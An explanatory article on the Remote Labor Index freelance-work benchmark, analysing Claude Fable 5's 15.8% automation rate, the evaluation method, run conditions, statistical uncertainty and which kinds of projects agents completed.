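# Which freelance projects Claude Fable 5 completed and failed on the Remote Labor Index

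## What the Remote Labor Index asks for and how work is accepted

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how much paid freelance work an AI system can complete. It consists of 240 projects that human professionals have already completed, in fields such as 3D modeling, architecture, video and data analysis. The AI gets the client's instructions and files and produces its own version of the work, which people compare with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, released the test in October 2025. The best system at the time completed 2.5% of the projects.

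Claude Fable 5 is a large language model that Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. It was the first of the company's powerful "Mythos" class to be open to general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said at the launch that safeguards route queries on some topics, including cybersecurity, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an RLI score of 15.8% for Fable 5, the highest up to then. Interpreting that score requires knowing what a project contains and what it takes to pass one.

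### The three parts of a project

Every project has a brief, a set of input files and a human deliverable. The brief is the client's written description of the work and the files to be delivered. The input files are the materials the client supplies, such as photographs, sketches or a voice recording. The human deliverable is a professional's finished work for the same brief, used as the standard of comparison. Anyone can download ten of the projects in *The RLI public set* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Each project's folder contains the brief as a text file, a folder of inputs and a folder with the professional's work. CAIS and Scale AI keep the other 230 projects private to lower the risk that future models are trained on them.

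One client wanted marketing animations for a new design of earbuds. The input files were five pictures: the earbuds from the back, the front and the top, the replaceable battery, and the charging case. The freelancer had to use these to make five video clips showing the silicone tips, the stem that swaps out for a fresh battery, the case, and the left and right markings. The client also ordered 3D models of the earbuds and the case. A deliverable is the complete set of files handed over at the end, so even good clips would leave the job unfinished if the models were missing. OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted this project in 2025 and failed.

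For an interactive dashboard on the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by how satisfied people are with their lives, the client supplied only one spreadsheet. The client asked for a self-contained web package with a shaded world map and a second chart that highlights whichever country the reader selects on the map. The job is almost entirely coding, whereas the earbuds project calls for modeling, animation and judgment about how a product should look on screen.

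### Where the projects came from, and their size

Most of the work comes from Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* drew on 358 verified freelancers there and cut 550 initial projects to 240. For less common kinds of work, it also includes pieces that were bought elsewhere or linked to with the author's permission.

The benchmark's makers kept a project only if a worker could complete it using just the brief and the input files. The professional's version also had to fulfill the brief, and the files had to open in the makers' web-based viewer, after conversion to another format if necessary. The makers blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones, but otherwise stayed close to the clients' wording. The remaining 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 job categories.

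Half of the projects took the professional 11.5 hours or less, and half cost $200 or less. A minority of very large jobs raises the means to 28.9 hours and $632.60. The largest recorded values are 450 hours and $22,500. Together the projects are worth $143,991.

The freelancers reported the prices and completion times themselves, often in round numbers. Some prices are the professional's estimate of a fair price for redoing the job from scratch, rather than what a client paid. The Remote Labor Index has a price for 95% of its projects and a completion time for 84%.

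### How an evaluator reaches a verdict

Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, runs the evaluations. Trained evaluators compare the two deliverables and record a verdict with reasons. Their training videos and documents include a list of faults typical of AI work, such as illegible lettering or a pixel image where the client ordered vector graphics (drawings stored as shapes, which stay sharp at any size).

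The evaluator opens the project in the web-based viewer, which can display spreadsheets, video, layered design files and building models alongside ordinary documents. The evaluator reads the brief to learn what the client wanted, then looks at the human deliverable to see what a professional produced, and only then examines the AI's files. On fewer than 20 projects, a short pop-up note gives special instructions, such as to disregard extra features in the human deliverable that the brief doesn't mention.

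The evaluator then has to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as the commissioned work. CAIS and Scale AI chose this standard to keep personal taste out of the verdict. Someone who dislikes flat cartoon graphics still has to pass a good flat cartoon if the client ordered one. The answer goes on a three-point scale:

1. The AI's deliverable does not satisfy the brief as well as the human one, or is of significantly lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
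2. It satisfies the brief as well as the human deliverable, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the conditions for a 2 and is also better overall than the human deliverable.

Neither of the first two ratings quite fits a deliverable that is somewhat worse than the professional's but still good enough for a client to accept. The Center for AI Safety's explanation of the index has the same ambiguity. It describes the standard once as quality that a paying client would accept and once as work at least as good as the professional's. These two tests will often give the same result, but when they don't, the evaluator has to choose between them.

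Comparing the AI's work with a professional's also keeps evaluators from expecting perfection. If the human deliverable has minor flaws or lacks a non-critical component, they may not mark the AI down for similar omissions. For example, if the professional's earbud clips never showed the left and right markings and the original client was content, an AI's clips could also leave them out and still earn a 2. This tolerance doesn't extend to a fault that makes the deliverable unusable. An evaluator who finds one stops there and fails the project.

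That rule saves time, but it also means the written reasons may give only the fault that ended the inspection. For example, an evaluator who finds that the main file will not open does not need to check whether the colors match.

The Remote Labor Index asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes on each comparison. In the 2025 round, they averaged 11.4 minutes, for work that had typically taken a professional more than a day. They could judge it that quickly because AI deliverables at the time often had glaring errors. Evaluations were expected to take longer as the work improved.

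Three evaluators vote independently on each project, and the majority decides the final verdict. Agreement between evaluators was 94.4% in 2025, but the faults in the work they judged then were mostly easy to see.

### The automation rate

The automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the human one. In terms of the scale:

automation rate = projects rated 2 or 3 ÷ all projects evaluated

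Each accepted project adds about 0.42 percentage points to the score on the full set of 240, whether it is rated 2 or 3.

A rating of 1 adds nothing to the automation rate, however close the work came to being acceptable. On the earbuds project, for example, one agent might deliver all five clips and both models, but with a battery stem that detaches in the wrong place, and evaluators might conclude that the client would send the work back. Another agent might deliver an empty folder. Both would get a 1. That is the right way to count for a client who wants to pay for finished work and do nothing further, but it leaves out a large difference for a designer who could repair the stem in half an hour.

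The RLI also measures partial progress with an Elo score, named after the system that ranks chess players. Evaluators compare two AI deliverables for the same project and judge which comes closer to completing it, or which is better if both complete it. Each system's score is computed from many such comparisons, together with comparisons between AI and human work, on a scale that fixes the human professionals at 1,000. Because Elo gives credit for near misses, it can rank systems differently from the automation rate. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more projects than OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, with an automation rate of 2.1% against 1.3%, but had a slightly lower Elo score, 441 against 454.

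The automation rate isn't weighted by price either, so a $22,500 project counts as much as a $50 one. Scale AI therefore also adds up the "dollars earned", the original human prices of the projects that an agent completed. Manus, the agent that led the first round, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720, or about 1.2% of the total value, so they were cheaper than average.

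### Work that the makers left out

The RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so it does not represent all remote work. Excluding whole categories left 45, and 23 remained after projects were collected and filtered.

The Remote Labor Index excludes many kinds of work because it needs fixed tasks with results that people can inspect right away. It leaves out tutoring and customer service because they require contact with clients, project management because it requires a team, and photography because someone must be physically present. It leaves out search engine optimization (getting a website to rank higher in search results) because the effects take time to appear. It also excludes desktop and mobile applications because its web-based viewer could not run them, and most legal work because of the personal information it contains.

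The lack of client contact also changes the projects that remained in the benchmark. A freelancer can normally ask the client about an unclear brief and send a draft for feedback. In the 2025 runs, the benchmark's standard instructions barred agents from asking questions, and no client could correct an agent's misreading of the brief before the evaluators saw the result.

The makers also excluded content writing, professional and business writing, and sales and marketing copywriting, because AI systems could already do many of those projects and including them would have told the makers little. None of the final 23 categories is for writing, although some projects include a written report.

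Leaving out work that AI does well makes the automation rate lower than it would be on a sample of everything that clients order. However, the makers did not remove individual projects that a model could already solve from the remaining categories, so the test was not built to contain only failures. Leaving out client contact and teamwork may make the rate higher, since an agent could complete all 240 projects and still be poor at handling a client who changes their mind. The RLI alone can't show which omission has the larger effect. The 15.8% automation rate applies to self-contained digital projects with little pure writing among them, and it does not mean that 15.8% of all freelance jobs can be automated.

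### Four kinds of failure in the 2025 results

The Remote Labor Index paper sorts the faults in its first results into four groups, based on the written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations. Those evaluations covered work by OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Manus, all much weaker than the models of 2026, so the percentages for each group are not a profile of Fable 5. The group labels are still useful for describing what goes wrong in a project.

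| Kind of failure | Share in 2025 | What it looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes; robotic voice-overs; web games that run but look amateurish |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds where the client ordered 8 minutes; missing source files |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Files that are damaged, empty or in a format the client cannot use |
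| Inconsistent files | 14.8% | A house whose appearance changes from one 3D view to the next |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one deliverable can have several faults. They may also be too low, since evaluators were told to stop looking once they found a critical flaw.

Some of these faults take more skill to notice than others. Anyone who opens the folder will notice an empty file or an 8-second video, and an agent could catch either by checking its work before submitting it. Spotting an inconsistency requires comparing two files. Poor quality is the hardest to identify, because the files may all be present and working while the work still falls short of what a professional would submit. Poor quality was already the most common fault in 2025.

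One submission can have several faults, as in a jewelry project that Scale AI described at the launch. The client supplied a picture of a ring and asked for the same ring with its diamond in a different cut. The agent ignored the picture and submitted two new AI-generated images. They looked amateurish (poor quality) and showed two different rings (inconsistency). Scale AI also counted the ignored picture as a failure to follow the brief, which has no label of its own among the four.

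## How many projects Fable 5 completed, and under what conditions

Claude Fable 5 completed 38 of the 240 projects, an automation rate of 15.8%. Many articles report 16.1%, an older figure that leaves out 22 projects. Both figures come from CAIS.

### Two scores for the same model

CAIS first published a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on verdicts for only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model before the run was complete, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The article also gives a worst case of 14.6%, the score on the full set if Fable 5 had failed every missing project. CAIS has since replaced the 16.1% with 15.8%, but Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 464* (2026), had already repeated the earlier figure without mentioning the missing projects.

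CAIS and Scale AI publish percentages and not counts, but the set is small enough to work the counts out:

- 35 ÷ 218 = 16.1% (the first score)
- 35 ÷ 240 = 14.6% (the worst case)
- 38 ÷ 240 = 15.8% (the full result)

No other whole numbers fit. With 34 accepted projects the first score would have been 15.6%, and with 36 it would have been 16.5%. So evaluators accepted three of the last 22 projects (13.6%), assuming none of the earlier verdicts changed. That is a little below the rate on the other 218, but one project more or less would move it by 4.5 points, and there is no sign that the late projects were unusually hard.

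Scale AI says it uses the 230 private projects for the leaderboard, but the scores there match fractions of 240, not 230. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 8.33%, for example, is 20 out of 240, and no whole number out of 230 gives it. The ten public projects therefore seem to count toward the score, although a model could have seen them in training. Even if Fable 5 had passed all ten for that reason, it would still have passed 28 of the other 230, or 12.2%.

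### How much of the score could be luck

Scale AI gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. For 38 successes in 240 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard one for proportions, runs from about 12% to 21%. If the 240 projects were a random sample from a much larger pool of similar work, any true success rate in that range would fit the result reasonably well.

CAIS published scores for two other models alongside Fable 5's. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's previous flagship, and GPT-5.5 is a model from OpenAI.

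| Model | Accepted, worked out from the percentage | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 38 of 240 | 15.8% | 12% to 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 | 8.3% | 5% to 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 | 6.3% | 4% to 10% |

Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8, a lead of 7.5 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the lead of roughly 2 to 13 points. Fable 5 is therefore very probably better at this kind of work, but "twice as good" is a rough description. Opus 4.8 completed only five more projects than GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

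These intervals cover only one source of error. The projects are not a random sample of freelance work. An agent might also succeed on a second attempt at a project it failed the first time, and three other evaluators might judge a borderline case differently.

### The computer, the programs and the limits

A language model on its own produces only text, so to make a video or a 3D model it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, use programs and save files. The Center for AI Safety ran Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programmers, and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex CLI.

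CAIS's only change to these scaffolds was to add screen control. The agent takes a screenshot, clicks or types, then takes another screenshot to see what happened. Without screen control, it could only use programs that accept typed commands, and much design software is awkward or impossible to use that way.

Each agent worked on a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. These included Blender, FreeCAD and OpenSCAD for 3D work and technical drawing, and GIMP, Inkscape and Scribus for graphics and layout. The agent also had Kdenlive for editing video, Audacity for editing sound, MuseScore for writing sheet music, and LibreOffice for documents and spreadsheets. All the programs CAIS names are free, whereas many freelancers use commercial software.

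Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, about twice the professionals' median time. For projects that required rendering, video encoding or simulation, it also got an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-center processor. CAIS set each model to high reasoning effort, which makes it reason longer before acting.

CAIS says it chose this set-up to keep conditions close to how people use these models for work, so it used commercial scaffolds instead of building its own. It also wanted to avoid a weak set-up that would make the models look less capable than they are.

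These two aims conflict slightly. Many people use Claude Code, but few give it a desktop with 30 design programs, a data-center GPU and a full day per job. The 15.8% is closer to what Fable 5 can do with good equipment than to what a typical customer would get from it. However, a typical customer can look at a draft and ask for changes, while CAIS's agents got no such feedback.

### The worker-critic loop

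CAIS supplied a partial substitute for that customer. In its worker-critic loop, one AI agent makes the work and a second reviews it and sends it back for revision:

1. The worker reads the brief, opens the input files and produces a first version of the deliverable.
2. The critic, a separate agent, opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, as a demanding client would.
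3. If the critic finds faults, the worker revises the deliverable.
4. The critic reviews the new version. The two continue until the critic is satisfied or the project's budget runs out.

Human evaluators come in only after the loop has ended. The critic's approval doesn't count toward the automation rate.

On the earbuds project, for example, a worker might finish the five clips, omit the 3D models and report the job finished. A critic that compares the folder with the brief should catch the omission. CAIS introduced the loop because worker agents tend to overrate their own output and rarely review it critically.

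The loop is well suited to the cruder faults of 2025, such as missing parts and damaged files, because a second agent can catch them by opening everything in the folder. It is less likely to help with work that is complete but amateurish, because the second agent would have to recognize professional quality. CAIS also tried using an AI agent to judge finished work, and it accepted far too much.

According to CAIS, the loop improves results and allows a larger budget to produce better work. That is plausible, but CAIS gives no figures for the same model with and without the loop, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 38 accepted projects are due to it. CAIS also doesn't specify which model played the critic. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each reviewed their own work, Fable 5 would have had the stronger critic, and part of its lead would come from better reviewing.

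### A larger budget for Fable 5

The three models did not work under identical conditions. CAIS allowed $50 per project for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but $150 for Fable 5. Its explanation is that Fable 5 costs more per token and needs a larger budget to finish most projects before the money runs out. (A token is the unit in which models read and write text, often a short word or part of a longer one.)

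The price difference justifies only part of that. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, gives Fable 5's price as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, twice the price of Opus 4.8. A $100 budget would therefore have bought Fable 5 as many tokens as Opus 4.8 got for $50.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per project | $50 | $150 |
| Price per million tokens read | $5 | $10 |
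| Price per million tokens written | $25 | $50 |
| Tokens the budget buys, if spent only on reading | 10 million | 15 million |
| Tokens the budget buys, if spent only on writing | 2 million | 3 million |

In practice an agent spends money on both, but the ratio is the same for any mix, so Fable 5 could use about one and a half times as many tokens as Opus 4.8. This assumes that both models split text into tokens in the same way. If Fable 5 needs more tokens for the same text, its advantage is smaller. But Anthropic describes Fable 5 as more token-efficient than its earlier models, based on a coding test. If that also holds for design work, the budget covered even more work.

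The extra tokens probably don't explain the whole lead over Opus 4.8. They only matter on projects where Opus 4.8 ran out of money, and CAIS says it chose the budgets so that this would not happen too often. CAIS has not published how often any model reached its limit, but suppose, as an illustration, that Opus 4.8 did so on 40 of the 240 projects, and that a larger budget would have let it pass those at Fable 5's overall rate of 15.8%. That would be about six more accepted projects, a third of the gap of 18. Closing the whole gap would require much less likely assumptions.

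Fable 5 also beat Opus 4.8 on Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks with results that can be checked. Its evaluators also ran both Claude models in Claude Code. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another article in The Batch, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled without help from another model, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of those tasks. This lead is proportionally smaller than the one on the RLI. GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the test, slightly higher than either Claude model, so its weak result on the RLI doesn't extend to all long tasks.

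The budgets also capped the cost of the run. If Fable 5 had used the full $150 on every project, CAIS would have spent $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 accepted deliverables, compared with the professionals' average price of $632.60. The actual cost was presumably well below that cap, since most runs were meant to finish within the budget. But because five out of six attempts failed, the cost per accepted deliverable can still be high even if each attempt cost little.

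### How much of the rise since 2025 is due to the model

The comparison with the first round is much less controlled. The agents of October 2025 had at most $30 per project. Scale AI ran them either in OpenHands, a scaffold that works through typed commands, or in a separate set-up with mouse and keyboard control, and reported the better result. Each 2026 agent could use both methods in the same set-up, and also had a larger budget and a critic. The older agents did have tools for generating images, speech and video.

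Manus, the leader of the first round, completed six projects, so the rise to Fable 5's 38 is 32 projects. It divides into two parts:

- **From Manus to Opus 4.8, 14 projects.** The model, the scaffold and the budget all changed, and CAIS added the critic. The published scores cannot separate these causes.
- **From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, 18 projects.** The scaffold and the loop stayed the same, and only the model and the budget changed.

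More than half of the rise therefore came from a step in which the model was the main difference. The earlier part is harder to interpret because both the model and the set-up changed. Claude Opus 4.6, the leader before the July update, completed ten projects in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, while Opus 4.8 completed 20 in the new set-up. That doubling may owe as much to the critic and the better-equipped desktop as to the newer model. A run of Opus 4.6 under the new conditions would help separate these effects, but CAIS has not published one.

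The closest the leaderboard comes to such a test is listing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings. It completed five projects at the default setting and six at medium. That difference is too small to mean anything, and the comparison doesn't test the critic or the scaffold.

### Whether Opus 4.8 did some of Fable 5's work

Fable 5's safeguards also complicate the score because they routed some prompts to Opus 4.8. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. Claude Code, the scaffold that CAIS used, switched models automatically. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

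How often this happened depended heavily on the subject. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, saw it on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, the rate was about 35%. CAIS gives no figure for the RLI.

The filters probably flagged few projects, since work such as an engagement ring or a set of earbud animations has nothing to do with the screened topics. But the filters did make mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page mentions a later update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms. A data-analysis project with medical figures might conceivably have triggered a false alarm.

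Any such switch probably lowered the score, because Opus 4.8 completes about half as many projects. If Opus 4.8 had done 8% of the projects at its usual rate of success, Fable 5's own rate on the rest would have been about 16.5%. If Opus 4.8 had done 35% of them, Fable 5's rate would have been about 20%. The first adjustment is well within the margin of chance, and the second assumes far too many switches for a set of mostly creative projects. The 15.8% is still a fair measure of what a customer could get from the public version of Fable 5, with its filters on.

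### Earlier and later scores

The table lists the main results by period, ordered by score. The counts are again calculated from the percentages, and all are consistent with a total of 240 projects.

| Period | System | Accepted | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% |
| | Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% |
| | GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% |
| | ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% |
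| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% |
| Added before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.8% |
| | Manus 1.6 Max | 7 | 2.9% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 6 | 2.5% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 1.3% |
| July 2026 | **Claude Fable 5** | **38** | **15.8%** |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| On the leaderboard by November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% |
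| | GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 17.9% |
| | Gemini Argon 4 | 41 | 17.1% |

Newer models don't always do better. The Decoder notes that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored below much older systems. The best score rose slowly until the summer of 2026, gaining only four projects between Manus and Opus 4.6. CAIS described the rise up to Fable 5 as more than fourfold. It is sixfold from the first round's 2.5% and slightly less than fourfold from Opus 4.6.

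Fable 5 led for only a few months. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reproduces the top five scores on the RLI leaderboard as of November 10, and all five models had overtaken Fable 5. Its direct successor, Fable 5.1, completed five more projects than Fable 5, a difference well within the range of chance. Fable 5.2 completed 56 more than Fable 5.1.

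Despite the size of the jump, human evaluators seem to have judged Fable 5.2 in the same way as Fable 5. The 41.3% appears on the benchmark's own leaderboard, where Scale Labs runs the evaluations. Anthropic published the same score in its own table of results. It noted there that it ran one of the robotics tests internally, but added no such note for the RLI. It refers readers to the model's system card (a long technical report that accompanies a release) for the methods. The 17.9% for Fable 5.1 also seems to come from the leaderboard, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model covers dozens of capability tests but has no section on the RLI.

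The conditions of the newer runs are less clear. Anthropic lists Fable 5.2's score at "high" effort, while the table's default is each model's highest available setting, so 41.3% may not be the model's best possible score. Fable 5.2 also costs less, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so it could use a quarter more tokens than Fable 5 if CAIS kept the $150 budget. Neither Anthropic nor Welingelichte Kringen states the budget, so part of the rise from 15.8% to 41.3% could again come from the set-up.

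CAIS responded to the November result by announcing that scores on the index double every three months. That is right on average, since scores rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, about four doublings, in a little over twelve months. The trend is a poor guide to future scores because, as Welingelichte Kringen points out, a percentage cannot exceed 100. One more doubling would bring the score to about 83%, and a second would be impossible.

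## The kinds of work that were accepted

There seems to be no public list of the 38 projects that Fable 5 completed. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gives only the total in its July report, and Scale AI's leaderboard shows one percentage per model, with no results by category. The leaderboard also lacks Fable 5's "dollars earned", a figure that would show whether the 38 were large or small jobs.

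The CAIS report includes only three Fable 5 deliverables, all of which fell short: an engagement ring, an animated ad for a tree-care company, and a floor plan with a bathroom design. The evidence for what Fable 5 did complete is indirect and consists of a remark by CAIS about recent models and the accepted work of older, weaker agents.

### The ring and the ad are not among the 38

CAIS states that none of the three deliverables would pass as finished work. Some press summaries wrongly described Fable 5's ring and ad as meeting a professional standard.

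The three examples are easy to mistake for accepted projects. CAIS puts them directly below the new scores but doesn't rule them out until the last paragraph of a long page. Of the three captions, only the ring's describes Fable 5's work as unprofessional. The ad's caption mentions smoother animation and better timing with the audio, and the floor plan's mentions greater accuracy. A reader who looked only at the pictures and captions could reasonably conclude that the ad had passed.

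An accurate summary can also pass on the confusion. Clark's newsletter follows the scores with a list of tasks that begins with the ring. Clark correctly calls them "assessed tasks", but someone summarizing the newsletter could easily change "assessed" to "completed". The Decoder avoided the problem by telling readers that the ring still looks unprofessional on closer inspection.

### What CAIS says about recent models

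The July report comes closest to describing accepted work in half a sentence of a passage on whether long jobs are harder for AI. CAIS writes there that current models take minutes to finish some work, such as digital art and coding, that would take a person hours.

CAIS has seen all the verdicts, so its choice of examples is some evidence of what was accepted. But the remark is about current models in general, and a model can finish a job without having the work accepted. "Digital art" is also vague and could mean illustrations, logos, game graphics or all of these. Based on the remark, the 38 probably include some code and some pictures, but we can't tell how many of each.

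CAIS also found that success rates do not fall as jobs take professionals longer, so the 38 are probably not just the quickest ones in the set.

### What agents completed in 2025

The evidence from the first round is more detailed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes the kinds of work on which at least one agent matched or beat the professional.

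| Kind of work | Examples of accepted work |
|---|---|
| Audio | Sound effects for a retro video game; separating a song's vocals from the accompaniment; joining a voice-over to intro and outro music |
| Images | Ads and logos |
| Writing | Reports |
| Data | Looking up information and collecting it from websites |
| Code | Interactive charts |

Video, 3D modeling, game development and architecture are among the benchmark's largest categories, but none of them appears among these examples.

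The list of accepted work probably contains few false successes, because the benchmark's makers rechecked every deliverable that the evaluators had passed. It may leave out some real successes, because they rechecked only a sample of the rejections. Two of the paper's authors reviewed 50 random comparisons and found no wrongly rejected work, but with a sample that small, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time. CAIS does not mention a similar recheck of Fable 5's 38 accepted projects.

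The accepted jobs were also modestly priced. The six agents' 25 acceptances were worth $5,768 in total, or about $230 each, which is close to the benchmark's median price and far below its mean. No agent earned more than $1,720 in total, so none completed a job with a recorded price of several thousand dollars.

### An old list beside new scores

Scale AI still has a short version of the 2025 list on its leaderboard page, under the label "Pockets of Success". The text dates from the launch, and the same passage describes automation as near zero and names Manus as the best agent. Fable 5 was at the top of the page's rankings in July 2026, so a visitor could easily mistake the list for a description of what Fable 5 can do.

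In November, Welingelichte Kringen presented Scale AI's list as the work that AI now does best. The article links the rise to 41.3%, Fable 5.2's score, with enormous improvement in reports, logos, sound effects and handling large amounts of data. The list is about a year older than that score, so it cannot support that claim.

The first round had 25 acceptances, or 27 with GPT-5's second run, in which it controlled a mouse and keyboard. Even if those were 27 different projects and Fable 5.2 repeated every one, the old list would cover only 27 of its 99. By the same reasoning, at least 11 of Fable 5's 38 projects are ones that no agent completed in the first round. The real number is probably higher, since several agents likely succeeded on the same easy projects.

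The published totals don't show whether those 11 or more are further logos and sound effects or include the first successes in video and 3D.

### The Halloween ads

Mazeika and colleagues illustrate two accepted deliverables. One is a pair of Facebook ads that Manus made for a client's Halloween sale. The client supplied pictures of recipes to use in the ads and asked for text that included the sale's name ("SPOOKTACULAR SALE"), the 20% sitewide discount, and the coupon code SPOOKY20. The client also wanted playful seasonal decoration to draw attention to the dishes and the offer.

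Manus made the ads with a model that generates images from written descriptions. The paper does not give the evaluators' reasons for accepting them, but the brief suggests why Manus could do this job.

The text is short and fixed, so an evaluator can check it letter by letter. The coupon code matters most, since a customer who types a misspelled code gets no discount. Evaluators could also check for illegible lettering in seconds.

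The rest of the brief is loose. There are many ways to draw a playful Halloween scene, and the brief as printed in the paper requires two ads but not editable source files. That suits an image generator, which produces finished pictures. If the client had ordered vector graphics, the same picture would probably have failed however good it looked.

The recipe pictures were probably the riskiest part, because an image generator often redraws what it is given and may change a dish slightly. That does little harm in a Facebook ad. In the engagement ring project, the client wanted an existing ring with a new stone, so a similar change would produce the wrong ring.

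### The interactive web visualization

The other accepted deliverable is an interactive web visualization by Claude Sonnet 4.5, very probably the World Happiness dashboard. Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*, an article about the paper, describes the successful example as an interactive dashboard made from an Excel table, with a world map and charts, which matches the World Happiness brief.

The client wanted visitors to be able to explore why some countries score higher than others. Besides the shaded map and the linked second chart, the client asked for each country's name and exact score to appear when a visitor pointed at or clicked on the country. All data had to come from the client's spreadsheet, and the design had to be easy to use and suit the theme of happiness.

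A language model can write nearly all of this kind of dashboard directly as code. Mazeika and colleagues say the agents can easily make simple web visualizations like this, but that such projects are only a small share of remote work.

Sonnet 4.5 also had the advantage of instructions to take screenshots of its output and check its code for errors, which the other agents' standard instructions did not include. A screenshot of a dashboard can reveal an empty map or unreadable labels, and the agent can then correct the code and check again.

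The evaluators' reasons are missing here too, but most of the requirements are functions that either work or don't, so an evaluator can test them directly. For example, clicking on Finland should show its name and score and highlight it in the second chart, and the evaluator can check the score against the spreadsheet.

The Washington Post (2026) was less impressed with AI versions of this dashboard, finding that they looked adequate at first glance but contained errors. Some countries were missing data for no apparent reason, text overlapped, and legends had the wrong colors or none.

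The article does not say which agents made those versions. If Sonnet 4.5's was not among them, its acceptance doesn't conflict with the article. If it was, the evaluators either missed the errors or thought a reasonable client would tolerate them. The makers' recheck makes an oversight less likely but doesn't rule it out. A country can go blank because the spreadsheet and the map file spell its name differently, and one small gap on a world map is easy to miss.

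### Why these jobs suited the agents

Sonnet 4.5 and Manus both failed the earbuds project. According to The Washington Post, Sonnet 4.5 made a poor 3D model. Manus made no 3D model, and its earbuds changed appearance from clip to clip.

The accepted jobs have far fewer parts that must match than the earbuds project, where every clip and model has to show the same product. Two Halloween ads can differ in style without harming the client, and a dashboard's map and second chart can use numbers from the same spreadsheet.

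The accepted jobs also didn't require the agents to operate design software. An image generator could make the ads, and Sonnet 4.5 could write the dashboard as code. Graham Neubig, who studies AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that a chatbot asked for a 3D model will usually write code to generate images of the object, whereas a person would open a modeling program. Writing code is a poor way to model earbuds, but a professional would also write code to build a dashboard.

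Mistakes in both jobs are also fairly easy to find. A wrong word in an ad is visible at a glance. Checking the dashboard takes longer, as the newspaper's examples show, but it requires only a few minutes of clicking and a look at the spreadsheet, with no specialist software. This helps the agent as much as the evaluator. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, game development and web development.

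The accepted audio jobs seem to fit the same pattern. Separating vocals from accompaniment, for instance, starts with one recording and can be done with free programs, and anyone can check the result by listening for the singer in the accompaniment.

But being able to write the product as code is not enough. Another client wanted a web game with a brewing theme. The Washington Post reported that the best AI version was playable, but the agent had ignored the theme.

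### How far the 2025 results apply to Fable 5

The results are most likely to carry over to Fable 5 for code. Fable 5 is a later and much stronger model from the company that made Sonnet 4.5, it worked in a scaffold designed for programmers, and CAIS gives coding as an example of work that current models finish quickly. If the benchmark contains other dashboards and charts of similar difficulty, Fable 5 probably completed most of them. It probably also completed reports and data collection projects, since these depend mainly on text. These are inferences, because neither CAIS nor Scale AI has published the verdict on Fable 5's work, even for the World Happiness project.

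The results for image work are less certain because the tools changed. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, criticizes the first round's set-ups, which gave agents one hour per project and little relevant software. The command-line set-up also strongly encouraged agents to use the image, speech and video generators that came with it.

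The 2025 successes therefore partly reflect what those generators did well. But the supplied video generator, an early version of Google's Veo 3, often got lettering wrong, which may help explain why no video work appears among the accepted examples.

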